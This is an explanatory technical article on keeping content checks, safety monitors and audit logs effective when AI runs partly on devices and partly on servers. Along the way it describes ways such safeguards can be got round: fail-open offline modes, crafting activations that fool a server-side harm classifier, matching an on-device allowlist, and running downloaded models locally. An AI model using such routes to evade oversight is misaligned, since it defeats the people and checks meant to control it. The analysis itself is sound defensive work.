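# Enforcing oversight and logging when AI runs partly on devices and partly on servers

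## How AI work is divided between devices and servers, and who controls each part

Many AI products run partly on the user's phone or laptop and partly on servers in a data centre. Such a product is a split deployment, and the place where data passes between the two parts is a split point. Developers build products this way mostly for practical reasons. A model on the phone works without a connection, costs the app's developer nothing per request and keeps private data on the device. But phones have limited memory. Apple's most capable on-device model has 20 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, and uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. When Apple introduced its third generation of models in 2026, it explained that the full set sits in slower storage because it would take up too much working memory. Requests that need more computing power go to a server.

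Dividing AI work between devices and servers complicates oversight. A company that runs a whole chatbot on its own servers can filter each answer, watch accounts for misuse and keep records, all in one place and without the user's help. When the work is divided, each filter, monitor and record has to be on either the device or a server, and whoever controls that machine may be able to remove it. For example, a laptop's owner can alter a program on the laptop, and a company can change what its server does without telling anyone.

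### Five ways to divide the work

The simplest division is routing, which sends each whole request to a model on either the device or a server. Apple Intelligence, the AI system in iPhones and Macs, works this way. According to Apple's privacy notice of September 2026, a model on the phone decides which notifications matter most, while a request for a picture in the Image Playground app goes to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI. The machine that runs the model has the request in readable form.

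A single model can also run on two machines. Language models process text through a stack of layers, each of which passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. In split inference, the device runs the first layers and a server runs later ones. *A Novel Hat-Shaped Device-Cloud Collaborative Inference Framework for Large Language Models* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this with the model Vicuna-7B. A small Nvidia computer ran the first two layers and the final output stage, and a server ran everything in between, receiving activations but never the words themselves.

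The same researchers tested a setup in which two models share the writing. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model on the device, about a hundredth of the size of the server's, drafts several tokens. The server's model then checks the draft in one pass, keeps the tokens before the first one that differs from its own choice, and discards the rest. Engineers call this method speculative decoding and the server's step "verification", but the step checks whether the large model would have written the same tokens, not whether the text is harmful. In this setup, both machines handle readable text.

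Alternatively, the device generates the whole output and a server checks or signs it. On some Windows PCs, Cocreator, the image generator in Microsoft Paint, makes the picture on the PC's own chip, but Microsoft's servers do the safety filtering. A server's signature is a cryptographic stamp on the finished file that lets others confirm later where the file came from.

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as files, programs and web services. Often the model runs on a server while its actions run on the user's device. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model runs in a data centre and chooses a command, which the user's computer executes. The company running the model has a record of the command and whatever result comes back. Anything else the command did to the user's files is visible only on the user's computer.

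Real products mix these. Apple's assistant Siri routes whole requests, and it also acts inside apps on the phone.

### The parties, and what each can do

Up to eight parties have some hold on a system like this. The table gives their usual positions, and particular products depart from it.

| Party | Can change | Can read | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device owner | Settings and apps; on an open PC, almost any software | Whatever the system displays or exports | AI features, optional logs, the network connection |
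| Operating-system maker | System software, local models, system routing, the list of servers a device accepts | Whatever its software sends back | Any system feature, through an update |
| App developer | The app's code, its choice of model, its own checks | What users enter, if the app uploads it | The app's AI features |
| Model developer | The model's training and built-in refusals | Prompts, if it also runs the service | Models it hosts, but not copies already on devices |
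| Cloud host | Hardware, and the software beneath its customer's | On an ordinary server, potentially everything | The machines |
| Network relay | Delivery and timing of traffic | Senders' network addresses, and message sizes | The connection |
| Employer's administrator | Policies on company devices | What management software reports | Individual features, whole apps |
| Outside auditor | Nothing in the running system | Published software, and records that others hand over | Nothing |

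One company often has several of these roles. When a request concerns a text in Apple's Messages app, Apple makes the operating system, the app and the model (the model in collaboration with Google, according to Apple's (2026) June announcement), and often hosts the cloud servers too. A safeguard that depends on two of these parties watching each other provides little protection when both are the same company.

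The operating-system maker has the strongest position on the device because everyone else's software runs on top of its own. *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* (Mitchell, 2026) suggests that the company controlling the interface may also control the routing decision. Apple's treatment of employers is consistent with this. During testing of the 2026 software, someone asked on Apple's developer forum whether an organisation could allow Apple Intelligence only if all processing stayed on the device. A product manager replied, in *Apple Intelligence Management*, that Apple offers no such setting. Administrators can turn off individual features that may use the servers, which is much less precise, though Apple said that further controls were coming.

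App developers have more freedom inside their own apps. On Android, Google's *Hybrid inference* guide describes four routing modes they can use, from device only to cloud only. On iPhones, according to Apple, they can call Apple's models or outside ones such as Claude and Gemini. Sending a prompt to an outside model involves another company.

How much control a cloud host has depends heavily on the design. In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to machines in Google's data centres. Google supplies the hardware and could presumably unplug it, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps complete control of the software, and that Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections that summer.

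### What a check, a monitor and a log need to see

"Oversight" covers at least three different activities here, and a machine that suits one of them may be useless for another.

A content check tests one input or output and can block or change it. The check must receive that item in a form it can interpret, before the user receives the output or the action takes place. It does not need the user's identity or any earlier request.

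A safety monitor is a program or a person that watches activity over time and raises an alarm or stops it. If someone breaks a harmful task into twenty innocent-looking requests, each may pass a content check, and only a monitor that can connect the requests has a chance of noticing. The monitor therefore needs something that links events, such as an account, a device or a session, and it must receive the events soon enough to intervene.

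An audit log is a record of what the system received, produced and did, kept so that someone can examine it later. Nobody has to read it at the time, but it must be complete, impossible to alter undetected, and still available when an investigator asks for it. The log may not need the full text. An encrypted copy is enough if someone still holds the key, and a digital fingerprint of a file is enough to show later that the file has not changed.

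A server in Apple's Private Cloud Compute has to decrypt a request to answer it, so a content check could run there, but the usual kind of monitor could not. According to Apple's 2024 design document, *Private Cloud Compute*, each request carries a single-use credential that authorises it without tying it to a user, and the server deletes the data once it has replied. Apple also left out any general-purpose logging mechanism, and only pre-specified and audited logs and metrics can leave the machine. Apple made these choices to protect privacy, but they remove the data that a monitor and an audit log need.

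### Enforced, detectable or promised

A simple way to judge how far others can rely on a check is to ask what the party running it loses by skipping it. If that party loses the output or the service, the check is enforced. If it keeps the output but leaves evidence that another party can see, the check is detectable. If it loses nothing and leaves no such evidence, the check is promised, and others have to trust that party to run it.

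Most statements about what happens on a company's servers are promises in this sense. Apple writes in its design document that when a provider says its cloud AI service does not log certain data, researchers generally cannot verify this, and a new version of the software could start logging without their noticing. Apple's public log of its Private Cloud Compute software is a detectable case. The log contains the fingerprint of every version and is append-only, which means that Apple could change or remove an old entry, but outsiders would be able to tell. Google's App Check is an enforced check. Developers can place it in front of a cloud model to confirm that a request comes from their genuine, unaltered app, and a tampered app that fails the check gets no answer from the model.

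Whether a check is enforced depends on who is trying to skip it. App Check binds a user who has modified the app, but the developer who switched it on can switch it off and lose only some protection against fraud and surprise bills. The check is therefore enforced against the user but relies on the developer's promise to keep it on. A claim that something is "enforced" is incomplete without the party it binds.

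A device can also skip checks by accident, when its connection drops. A system fails closed if it stops when it cannot complete a check, and fails open if it carries on. An app that switches to a local model whenever the phone is offline fails open for every check on the server, so a user can avoid all of them by turning on airplane mode.

Two hardware techniques can help enforce some promises. One is the enclave, or trusted execution environment, an area the hardware isolates so that the rest of the machine, including its administrator's tools, should be unable to read or change what runs inside. Intel and Nvidia both sell chips with enclaves, and Apple uses such chips in Google's data centres, although it says it does not rely on them alone.

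Remote attestation lets one machine check which software another is running. The second machine's hardware signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the loaded software, and the first machine compares that fingerprint with the ones it accepts.

In Private Cloud Compute, the user's phone checks each server's software fingerprint against Apple's public log and encrypts requests only for servers whose fingerprints are listed, so a server with unlisted software receives nothing it can read. This check enforces which software handles a request, but doesn't establish that the software discards the data. Researchers have to determine that by inspecting the software, and the phone can send requests before they have done so. Apple has committed to publishing each version within 90 days of its entry in the log, so a flaw or a deliberate change could be in use for weeks before any outsider had the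 chance to find it.

### One request, followed from machine to machine

Suppose an iPhone owner types "Summarise Dana's last message and tell her I can come" to Siri. The phone runs iOS 27, the 2026 version of Apple's operating system. Dana's message is in a third-party messaging app whose developer has connected it to Siri.

1. *On the phone.* Siri's coordinating software, which Apple calls the system orchestrator, finds the message through the phone's search index and consults the App Toolbox, which MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* describes as identifying the app tools that might help with a request. Both work entirely on the device, according to Apple (2026) in its announcement of the new Siri. Apple controls this stage, although the app's developer decided what the index may contain. The phone holds the message and the request in readable form, and nothing has left it.

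2. *Still on the phone.* Apple's software picks a model. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* reports that processing of personal data happens mostly on the iPhone. If that happens here, the local model writes the summary and the reply, and there is no split point at all. Suppose instead that the software chooses a server.

3. *Outbound split point, from phone to server.* The phone encrypts the prompt for a small set of servers that it has already verified, and sends it through a relay that an independent company operates. The relay's operator learns the phone's network address and cannot read the contents. Behind the relay, Apple's load balancer, which spreads requests across machines, receives enough information to choose a model but neither the address nor the owner's identity.

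4. *On the server.* Dana's message is readable again, inside a machine that runs Apple's software. The building may be Apple's or Google's. Apple's largest model, which it reserves for demanding work such as using tools, runs on Google Cloud, so a request that ends in an action could well go there. By design neither company's staff can read the message. Apple may still collect the approximate size of the request, the feature involved and the time it took.

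5. *Return split point, from server to phone.* The summary comes back along with a proposed action, sending a reply to Dana. Apple does not spell out this handover for every kind of request, but the app that has to send the reply is on the phone, so the action almost certainly happens there.

6. *On the phone.* Siri passes the text to the messaging app, which can send it without opening on screen, as Apple shows developers with a demonstration app. The reply then travels through the messaging company's servers. That is no split point, since those servers do none of the AI's work, but the company can read the reply unless its service encrypts messages from end to end.

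The last stage on the phone has the firmest safeguard in the sequence. An answer on Apple's developer forum, *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, says developers can require the owner to unlock the phone before an action runs. With that requirement in place, a stranger who picks up the phone can't send a message without unlocking it. Confirmation prompts are less certain because the system decides when to show them based on its own estimate of risk. In *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer gives deletion as an example of an action that triggers one, so a friendly two-line reply might be sent without a prompt unless the app's developer has asked for it.

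Apple says that it uses guardrail models for different languages to check the content of text, but it does not say whether they run on the phone, on the server or on both. If they run on the server, they are part of the software that outsiders can inspect.

A monitor could connect this request with the owner's earlier ones only if it ran on the phone, because the server isn't given the owner's name and doesn't keep earlier requests. The main record of what crossed the split points is also on the phone, in a report of requests sent to Private Cloud Compute, which the owner can export. The owner has to turn the report on, and loses nothing by leaving it off. It covers only requests that leave the device, so it would have no entry for the summary or the reply if the local model had written them.

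## What a server can check when a model is cut between two machines

A server that receives whole requests, like Apple's, can run a content check on their text. When a device and a server each run part of the same model, the server may receive only activations, and text filters don't work on those. Such a server can still check some things, partly because activations reveal much more than they appear to.

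### What reaches the server

In split inference, the device breaks the prompt x into tokens and replaces each with its embedding, a list of numbers the model has learned for that token. It runs the embeddings through the first few layers and sends the resulting activations, h = f1(x), to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, f2(h), which produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, and picks the next token of the answer. The two machines repeat this for each new token. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (2025) points out that the output matches the undivided model's unless someone alters the weights on one side.

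In this design, the server's operator never receives the prompt as text but has the complete answer, because the server chose every token of it. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, describe the protocol this way and so concentrate on the privacy of the prompt. An ordinary text filter on the server could check each answer as it is generated, and an answer usually reveals the question.

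A U-shaped split closes this gap by also giving the device the last layers, as Xie and colleagues did in their Vicuna-7B test. One set of activations then crosses the network in each direction, as *RAC* (2026) describes, but no text does. This privacy slows the response because activations are much larger than text. In the test, with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, the user waited 3.57 seconds for the first token of the answer, including 3.2 seconds for moving activations between the machines.

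In draft-and-verify generation, or speculative decoding, the server's large model normally receives both the prompt and the device's drafted tokens, so the operator has the prompt, the answer and every activation the large model produces. Xie and colleagues combined drafting with a U-shaped split. Their device sends the activations of the drafted tokens instead of the tokens themselves, so the server again receives no text.

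Another design divides the work by time. A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates the answer token by token. Phones are slow at processing the prompt but reasonably quick at generating the answer. *P/D-Device* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a project at Huawei, therefore has a server process the prompt and write the opening of the answer while the phone catches up. The phone sends the prompt as text, after removing details such as real names and phone numbers. The server returns the first token and then a preset number of further tokens, and the phone's own model writes the rest. If the server supplies 20 tokens of a 500-token answer, its operator has the prompt and 4% of the reply.

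That 4% may not be enough to judge the exchange. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) distinguishes a prompt with malicious intent from an exchange in which the model complies, and notes that one model may comply with a prompt when another does not. In the Huawei design, the phone may run a different, smaller model from the server's, in which case the server's opening words are weak evidence of what the phone will write.

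The table compares the designs. Its last column shows what the user still gets if the server refuses to do its part.

| Design | Prompt reaches server as text | Activations on server | Answer reaches server as text | User's result if the server refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split inference | No | Those the device sends, and those of later layers | Yes | No answer |
| U-shaped split | No | Those the device sends, and those of the middle layers | No | No answer |
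| Draft-and-verify | Yes | All of the large model's | Yes | The small model's answer |
| Draft-and-verify over a U-shaped split | No | As in a U-shaped split | No | The small model's answer |
| Prompt/token division | Yes, minus what the device removed | All of the server model's | Only the opening | The device model's answer, after a longer wait |

A server can enforce a check only if its refusal denies the user the output. Split inference and the U-shaped split keep most of the model off the device, but that is enough only if the user can't obtain the missing layers or can't run them. Many of the models that researchers split this way are free to download. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a U-shaped split of Mistral 7B between a desktop graphics card and a rented server about 80 milliseconds away, which produced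 roughly 9 tokens a second. The same card could run the whole model at about 39 tokens a second, so a user whose request the server refused could get a faster answer by running the model locally.

### Recovering the prompt from activations

Fan and Wang used an attack called ActInv to measure how much of a prompt a server's operator could recover from activations, which a person can't read directly. The operator starts with random embeddings in place of the unknown prompt, runs them through a copy of the device's layers, and compares the result with the activations the server received. Because every step in those layers is smooth arithmetic, the operator can use calculus to find how to adjust each embedding to bring the two closer. After 2,000 rounds, the operator replaces each embedding with the nearest real token to get a reconstruction of the prompt.

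Tests of the attack covered ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and left the first five layers on the device. One set of prompts contained general questions and the other contained patients' questions to doctors. The attack recovered more than 98% of the original tokens on every Qwen3 model. Its lowest recovery rate was 92%, on the smallest Falcon3 model. Recovering one prompt from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took about seven minutes on a single high-end gaming graphics card.

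Keeping more layers on the device reduces recovery a little. In a harder test with the smallest Qwen3 model, the device also set half of its activations to zero before sending them. Recovery on general questions then fell from 99% with two layers on the device to 70% with seven.

ActInv needs a copy of the device's layers, which a company that supplied the whole model will have. Cunningham assumes that the operator lacks these layers, and suggests that organisations retrain them privately to keep them from the operator. His paper calls reconstruction "computationally intractable" for anyone without the embeddings, but in his own experiment a small neural network identified 59% of tokens when two layers preceded the cut and 35% when eight did. He trained it on about 880 pairs of activations and tokens, with no access to the local layers. The test set was small, and results varied by about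 ten percentage points between runs. Cunningham regards these rates as a floor because the network predicted each token without using its neighbours.

A later experiment suggests that private retraining gives little protection. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, retrained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and cut it after its sixth layer. An attacker who had only the public version of the device's layers recovered 94.2% of tokens from activations alone. With the retrained layers, the attacker recovered 94.8%. The retraining was brief, and changing the layers more drastically might protect better, but an organisation would have to show that it does.

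In Politis and Pappas's tests, the attack that recovered 94.2% of tokens reproduced only about 14% of the 32-token passages without an error, so an attack can recover most tokens and still copy few passages perfectly. They also found that recovery depends heavily on the kind of text. A simpler attack recovered 63% of tokens in Wikipedia passages, 65% in computer code, and 100% in made-up clinical notes written from templates.

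*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of keeping prompts from a cloud provider and reports a much more favorable figure for split inference, a 0% leak. However, its test of split inference sent the server random numbers, which contain no information about the prompt, instead of real activations. The 0% means only that no readable tokens left the device, and the test did not measure whether real activations would have revealed them.

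Adding ordinary random noise to the activations before sending them is a poor defence. On the smallest Qwen3 model, Fan and Wang found that the attack still recovered 87% of tokens in general questions at one noise level. Ten times as much noise cut that to 3%, but it also made the answers much worse. Their average score, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 2.64 to 0.54 out of 4.

Their own defence, PriPert, estimates which disturbances to the activations would disrupt a reconstruction most. Its preferred version uses those estimates to set a chosen share of the values to zero. With half the values set to zero, recovery on the smallest Qwen3 model fell to 31%, compared with 86% when the device dropped the smallest half. Answers scored 2.92 on average, compared with 3.22 at PriPert's mildest setting.

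The trade-off between privacy and accuracy is worse on the 30-billion-parameter model, which is closer to what people would want a server for. The same setting left 41% of its tokens recoverable, and the accuracy score dropped from 3.85 at the mildest setting to 2.82. PriPert also took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful desktop graphics card, about four times as long as random noise, and would presumably take longer on a phone.

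### A classifier that reads activations

A server-side monitor could classify the activations directly, without recovering the text. The operator could collect prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run each one through the model, and record the activations at one of the server's layers. A simple classifier then learns a weight for each activation. During normal service, the server computes a score s = w·h + b, where w is the list of weights, h is the list of activations, and b is a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the server withholds the next token or raises an alarm. Computing the score takes far less computation than running a layer, and the operator can use whichever of the server's layers best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

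Detectors like this already exist for models that run in one place. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes JBShield, which checks for jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get around a model's refusals. JBShield derives one direction in activation space from the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and a second from the differences between jailbreaks and plainly harmful prompts. It flags a prompt whose activations point far enough along both directions.

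Cutting a model between two machines complicates training the classifier, which has to learn from activations like those that devices will send. A company that supplied both halves can generate as many of these as it wants. If customers retrain their local layers in private, however, the classifier will receive activations unlike the ones it learned from. The server's layers must still be able to use those activations, which should limit how different they can become.

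No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured such a monitor under split inference, with or without protective noise. Its false-alarm rate and its strength against a user who tampers with the device's half of the model are open questions. A user who controls f1 can send the server any numbers, not just those a typed prompt would produce, and could search for activations that score as harmless but still draw a harmful answer out of the later layers.

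The nearest thing to a test replaces the split with encryption. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on data it can't read and return an encrypted result, which only the user's key can open. Min and colleagues worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, in this setting. The server evaluates a safety check on the encrypted prompt, or on the model's encrypted activations, and obtains an encrypted verdict g, which is 1 for safe and 0 for harmful. It then combines the model's answer Y with a stock refusal R:

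Z = g·Y + (1 − g)·R + ε

The user decrypts the answer when g is 1 and the refusal when g is 0. Encrypted arithmetic is approximate, so g may come out at 0.01 when it should be 0, leaving a faint trace of the forbidden answer that a determined user could find. The server hides that trace by adding random noise, the last term ε, which shrinks to almost nothing when the verdict is "safe". Min and colleagues adapted JBShield and two other detectors to this scheme and report that the encrypted versions blocked jailbreaks nearly as well as the originals.

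Under this scheme, a server can check a prompt that its operator cannot read. The scheme also enforces the check, because a user whose prompt fails receives only a refusal. This assumes, as the researchers do, that the user's software follows the encryption protocol. But the operator doesn't learn the result of the check either, so it can't monitor safety by counting an account's blocked prompts or noticing that one user has tried forty jailbreaks in an hour.

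Homomorphic encryption is also very slow. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that fully homomorphic encryption, the type that allows any calculation, is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary processing for models above 100 million parameters. At that rate, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take about 28 hours to 12 days. Cunningham gives a slowdown of 100 to 1,000 times, which would mean 17 minutes to three hours. The estimates don't overlap, and neither paper measured the speed of an encrypted language model, so the true figure for a given model could be far from both.

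Agyemang and colleagues add that the technique's speed doubles roughly every year, and that encrypted inference on a 7-billion-parameter model could become practical in five to ten years. Ten years of doubling would make it about 1,000 times faster, but based on their own estimate of the current slowdown, encrypted answers would still be 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones. Companies that want to hide prompts from their server staff sooner are more likely to use enclaves, which Cunningham lists as only two to three times slower.

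### Whether hiding the prompt rules out monitoring

The argument for giving up on monitoring on the server is that it requires access to what the user asked, which these designs hide from the server.

Split inference without protective noise does not keep the prompt secret. An operator could recover the text with something like ActInv and pass it to an ordinary filter. At seven minutes per prompt, this is too slow to run before each answer, but fast enough for an investigator to use on saved activations after an incident. An operator who recovered prompts routinely would defeat the purpose of splitting the model.

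Even where noise protects the text, the argument overstates what a monitor needs, which is only enough information to tell whether a request is harmful. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so identifying one token takes up to 15 bits, and a 36-token prompt can hold up to 540 bits, though real sentences hold fewer because they are predictable. A verdict of harmful or harmless takes one bit, so noise could in principle destroy most of the information in the prompt and still preserve the verdict.

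By the data processing inequality, once the device adds random noise to the activations h, nothing the server computes from the result can contain more information about the verdict than h did. The best possible monitor of the noisy activations is therefore no better than the best monitor of the clean ones, and is usually worse.

An invented example gives a sense of how much worse. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful prompts follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 3. A common measure of such a classifier is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference between two such scores has mean 3 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so

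AUC = Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve value falls below z. Now let the device's protective noise add an independent error with standard deviation 2 to every score. Each score's variance rises from 1 to 1 + 4 = 5, the variance of the difference becomes 10, and

AUC = Φ(3/√10) ≈ 0.83.

A service with millions of ordinary users has to keep false alarms rare, which makes the noisy classifier's AUC of 0.83 much less impressive than it sounds. If the operator sets the threshold so that only 1% of harmless prompts trigger it, the clean classifier catches about 75% of harmful prompts and the noisy one about 16%. The noisy classifier would be nearly useless as a content check that judges each prompt on its own.

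A monitor that can link requests detects harmful use more accurately, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If an account sends four harmful prompts and the monitor averages their scores, the variance falls from 5 to 1.25. Comparing that account with one that sent four harmless prompts gives an AUC of about 0.97, nearly as good as before the noise was added. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each account's prompts are all harmful or all harmless, whereas a careful attacker would hide harmful prompts among harmless ones. Even so, it suggests that protective noise weakens checks on single prompts more than checks on whole accounts, provided the service gives the monitor the data it needs to link requests.

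Real defences don't add normally distributed noise to a classifier's score. PriPert removes the values that matter most for reconstructing the prompt, and nobody has measured whether a harm classifier needs the same ones. One example from Fan and Wang suggests that some meaning gets through. PriPert set 70% of the activations to zero for a prompt about why some people enjoy being scared. The attack recovered garbled text in several languages, with an occasional recognisable word, but the model still replied with a sensible paragraph about adrenaline and horror films.

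The server's layers had evidently picked up the subject from the same damaged activations. That should hold for any useful version of split inference, because a server can't help answer a request without identifying its subject. Harmfulness often follows from the subject, and a classifier should be able to detect it in those cases. But a nurse and a poisoner may ask about the same drug, and the noise could remove the few words that distinguish their requests.

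An operator who can train a classifier to detect harmful requests from activations can train another to detect signs of illness, debt or political opinion, and users can't tell how many are running. In ordinary split inference, users have to rely on the operator's promise to check only for harm. The encrypted scheme of Min and colleagues avoids this problem because the operator never learns any classifier's result.

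## Content checks on the device, and conversations shared between two models

A check that runs on the user's phone or laptop, usually called a filter or a guardrail, doesn't require anyone to trust a server's operator, because the text can stay on the device. But the developer has to trust a machine that the user controls. The check also has to share the device's memory, battery and processing time with the model.

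### How a filter works, and what it costs

The simplest filter is a classifier, a second model that reads the prompt or the answer and scores it for harm. Developers can test and replace it without changing the main model. But it needs its own memory, and it must run again for every token the main model writes if it is to stop a harmful answer before the user has read it.

A probe is a tiny classifier that runs on the main model's activations, like the one a server could run in split inference, and it needs much less computation. But the main model learned to predict text, so its activations may not separate harmful answers from harmless ones very clearly.

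*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) compares one filter of each kind with ToRA, its own compromise between the two. When a model writes for a single user, the processor spends most of each step fetching weights from memory and has computing power to spare. ToRA uses that power to run a checker alongside the main model. The checker takes the output of the model's lower 14 layers and runs it through the upper 14, with small trained corrections added to the weights, to produce a harm score instead of a next token. The processor fetches each shared weight once for both computations, so the checker adds very little delay. If the score crosses a threshold, the device can stop the answer mid-sentence.

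The table gives results for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers set each filter's threshold to wrongly flag at most 5% or 1% of a sample of harmless answers, then tested the filter on 813 harmful ones. The fourth column shows how often the 5% setting wrongly flagged harmless answers from a different dataset. A MiB is about a megabyte.

| Filter | Harmful answers caught, 5% setting | Harmful answers caught, 1% setting | False alarms on other data, 5% setting | Extra time per token | Extra memory in a long conversation |
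|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | 84.7% | 61.0% | 8.6% | 85.9% | 2,049 MiB |
| Probe (SingProbe) | 71.8% | 48.5% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 6.3 MiB |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 8.3% | 3.5% | 9.3 MiB |

The separate classifier cut the model's speed from 336 tokens a second to 181, while ToRA cut it only to 325. Two gigabytes of extra memory would also be a serious burden on a phone.

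False alarms are a bigger problem than speed. At ToRA's measured rate of 8.3%, someone who received 20 harmless answers a day would lose one or two of them. Everyday questions may trigger fewer false alarms than the questions in safety datasets, but a product would probably need a rate closer to 1%, at which ToRA missed two in five harmful answers.

The checker also needed special training to catch harm early. When the researchers trained it with labels only on finished answers, it caught 19.9% of harmful answers while the text was still arriving. Adding labels at 128 points within each answer raised that to 83.5%.

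These results may not hold on phones. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured accuracy only on this very small model, and speed only on a single workstation graphics card. They estimate that ToRA needs 41% more arithmetic than the model alone. This adds almost no time on a processor that would otherwise be idle, but it presumably still drains a phone's battery.

### Checks at several points around a small model

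Developers can also place several filters around one model. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) does this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model of the kind organisations run on their own machines.

Their system first compares a request with a list of harmless patterns and admits it immediately if it matches. Otherwise, a rule for known harmful wording or a classifier from Meta can reject it. A second stage identifies what the user wants and can add instructions for the model, for example when someone shows signs of self-harm. A third stage looks for relevant documents. The last stage screens the finished answer for harm, compares it with other versions the model generates, and checks it against any documents the third stage found. The system records each decision and the rule or evidence behind it.

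In a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, SAFESHIELD blocked 88% of the harmful ones, while the model's own refusals blocked 69%. But SAFESHIELD also rejected 10.5% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.5% for the model alone. On the same prompts, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, an existing toolkit, rejected no harmless ones but blocked only 52% of the harmful ones.

The checks shorten the wait when they reject a prompt but lengthen it for acceptable requests. On 400 harmful prompts from another benchmark, the full system took 0.3 seconds on average and the unprotected model 2.5 seconds, because rejecting a prompt is quicker than answering it. Removing the input check let more prompts reach the later stages and raised the average to 4 seconds. Removing the output check as well lowered it to 2.4 seconds. The researchers caution against treating such differences as the time a single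 stage adds, and they don't report memory use.

In another of their experiments, the input check recorded its rejections but did not act on them, so the requests went ahead anyway. The share of harmful requests that the system stopped fell from 81.5% to 54%. The remaining checks and the model's own refusals presumably caught the harmful requests that were still stopped. A developer who sees a request logged as "rejected" therefore needs to know whether the system acted on the rejection.

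Running such a system on a user's device creates a weakness that this test didn't cover. The list of harmless patterns overrides the other input checks, so a user who can read the device's files could bypass those checks by wording a harmful request to match one of the patterns.

### Filters in the operating system's AI interface

Many app developers never handle a model or a filter directly. They send a prompt to the operating system and receive either an answer or an error.

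On Apple's devices, the Foundation Models framework handles content checks. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that Apple trains the guardrails and applies them to the model's input and output. The input includes the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and the model's calls to tools. When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error and its developer decides what to show the user. Apple still holds developers responsible for their apps and recommends that they add their own safeguards, such as a list of forbidden keywords or a classifier.

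Developers can only partly relax Apple's filter. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a post on Apple's forum, the developer of a snooker app describes testing the iOS 27 beta. The default filter blocked the request "Tell me about Judd Trump", which names a well-known player. A permissive setting fixed the problem when the model answered in plain text, but had no effect when the app asked for structured data, such as a name and nationality to display on a card, because Apple keeps the default filter for that kind of output.

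Apple relies on developers to report such mistakes. In the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer complained that the filter rejected any news article about someone dying. Apple replied to a similar complaint, in *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, by suggesting rewording the prompt or filing a feedback report with the details attached. Relying on these reports protects users' privacy but skews what Apple learns. Developers have much more reason to report a filter that blocks harmless text than one that lets harmful text through, and they may never find out that harmful text got through.

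On Android, apps reach Google's small model, Gemini Nano, through a system service called AICore. Google's *Send custom requests to Gemini Nano with GenAI Prompt API* describes how developers can have their apps send the model their own text and images. Google is even blunter than Apple about developers' responsibility. Its *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes them "solely responsible" for the safety of their app's user experience.

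Microsoft's Cocreator, by contrast, relies on the company's servers for filtering, so Microsoft can change the filter at any time without touching the PC.

### What keeps a filter in place

Three ordinary protections make a filter on a device hard to remove. With signed software, the device runs only system code that carries the maker's cryptographic signature, so an altered filter won't start. A locked interface lets apps send prompts to the model only through a system service that applies the filter. Encrypting the model's weights or hiding them from apps stops someone from copying the model and running it elsewhere without the filter.

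All three depend on the operating system, and an attacker who takes control of it may be able to get around them. Google introduced the on-device AI seal, or AISeal, in October 2026 to address this. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as a vault inside the phone. It is a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own small operating system. A hypervisor, a program that runs beneath Android, keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from everything else.

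Google designed the vault to keep personal data safe even if an attacker fully controls Android. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview* states that the hypervisor also protects the integrity of the code inside, which is the protection a filter needs. Google reports that this hypervisor has earned SESIP Level 5, a demanding security certification.

So far the vault mainly stores data. Ang and Jiang describe running models inside it as a future integration. Sada El-Balad's *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك* ("A black box inside your phone") reports that protected storage has begun to reach phones, but that Google has given no date for models or agents. Farina, Della Corte and colleagues (2026) say in *AnBridge* that moving existing AI software into a protected virtual machine is also difficult, because code there has to follow a different programming model.

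Once models can run in the vault, keeping the model and the filter there together can prevent Android from bypassing the filter. Android still decides when the virtual machine gets processor time, and the Android Open Source Project acknowledges that a malicious host can keep the machine from ever running. If only the filter is in the vault, a compromised Android could leave it idle and show the model's answer anyway. If both are inside and answers can leave only after the filter has passed them, stopping the virtual machine also stops the answers, so the system fails closed.

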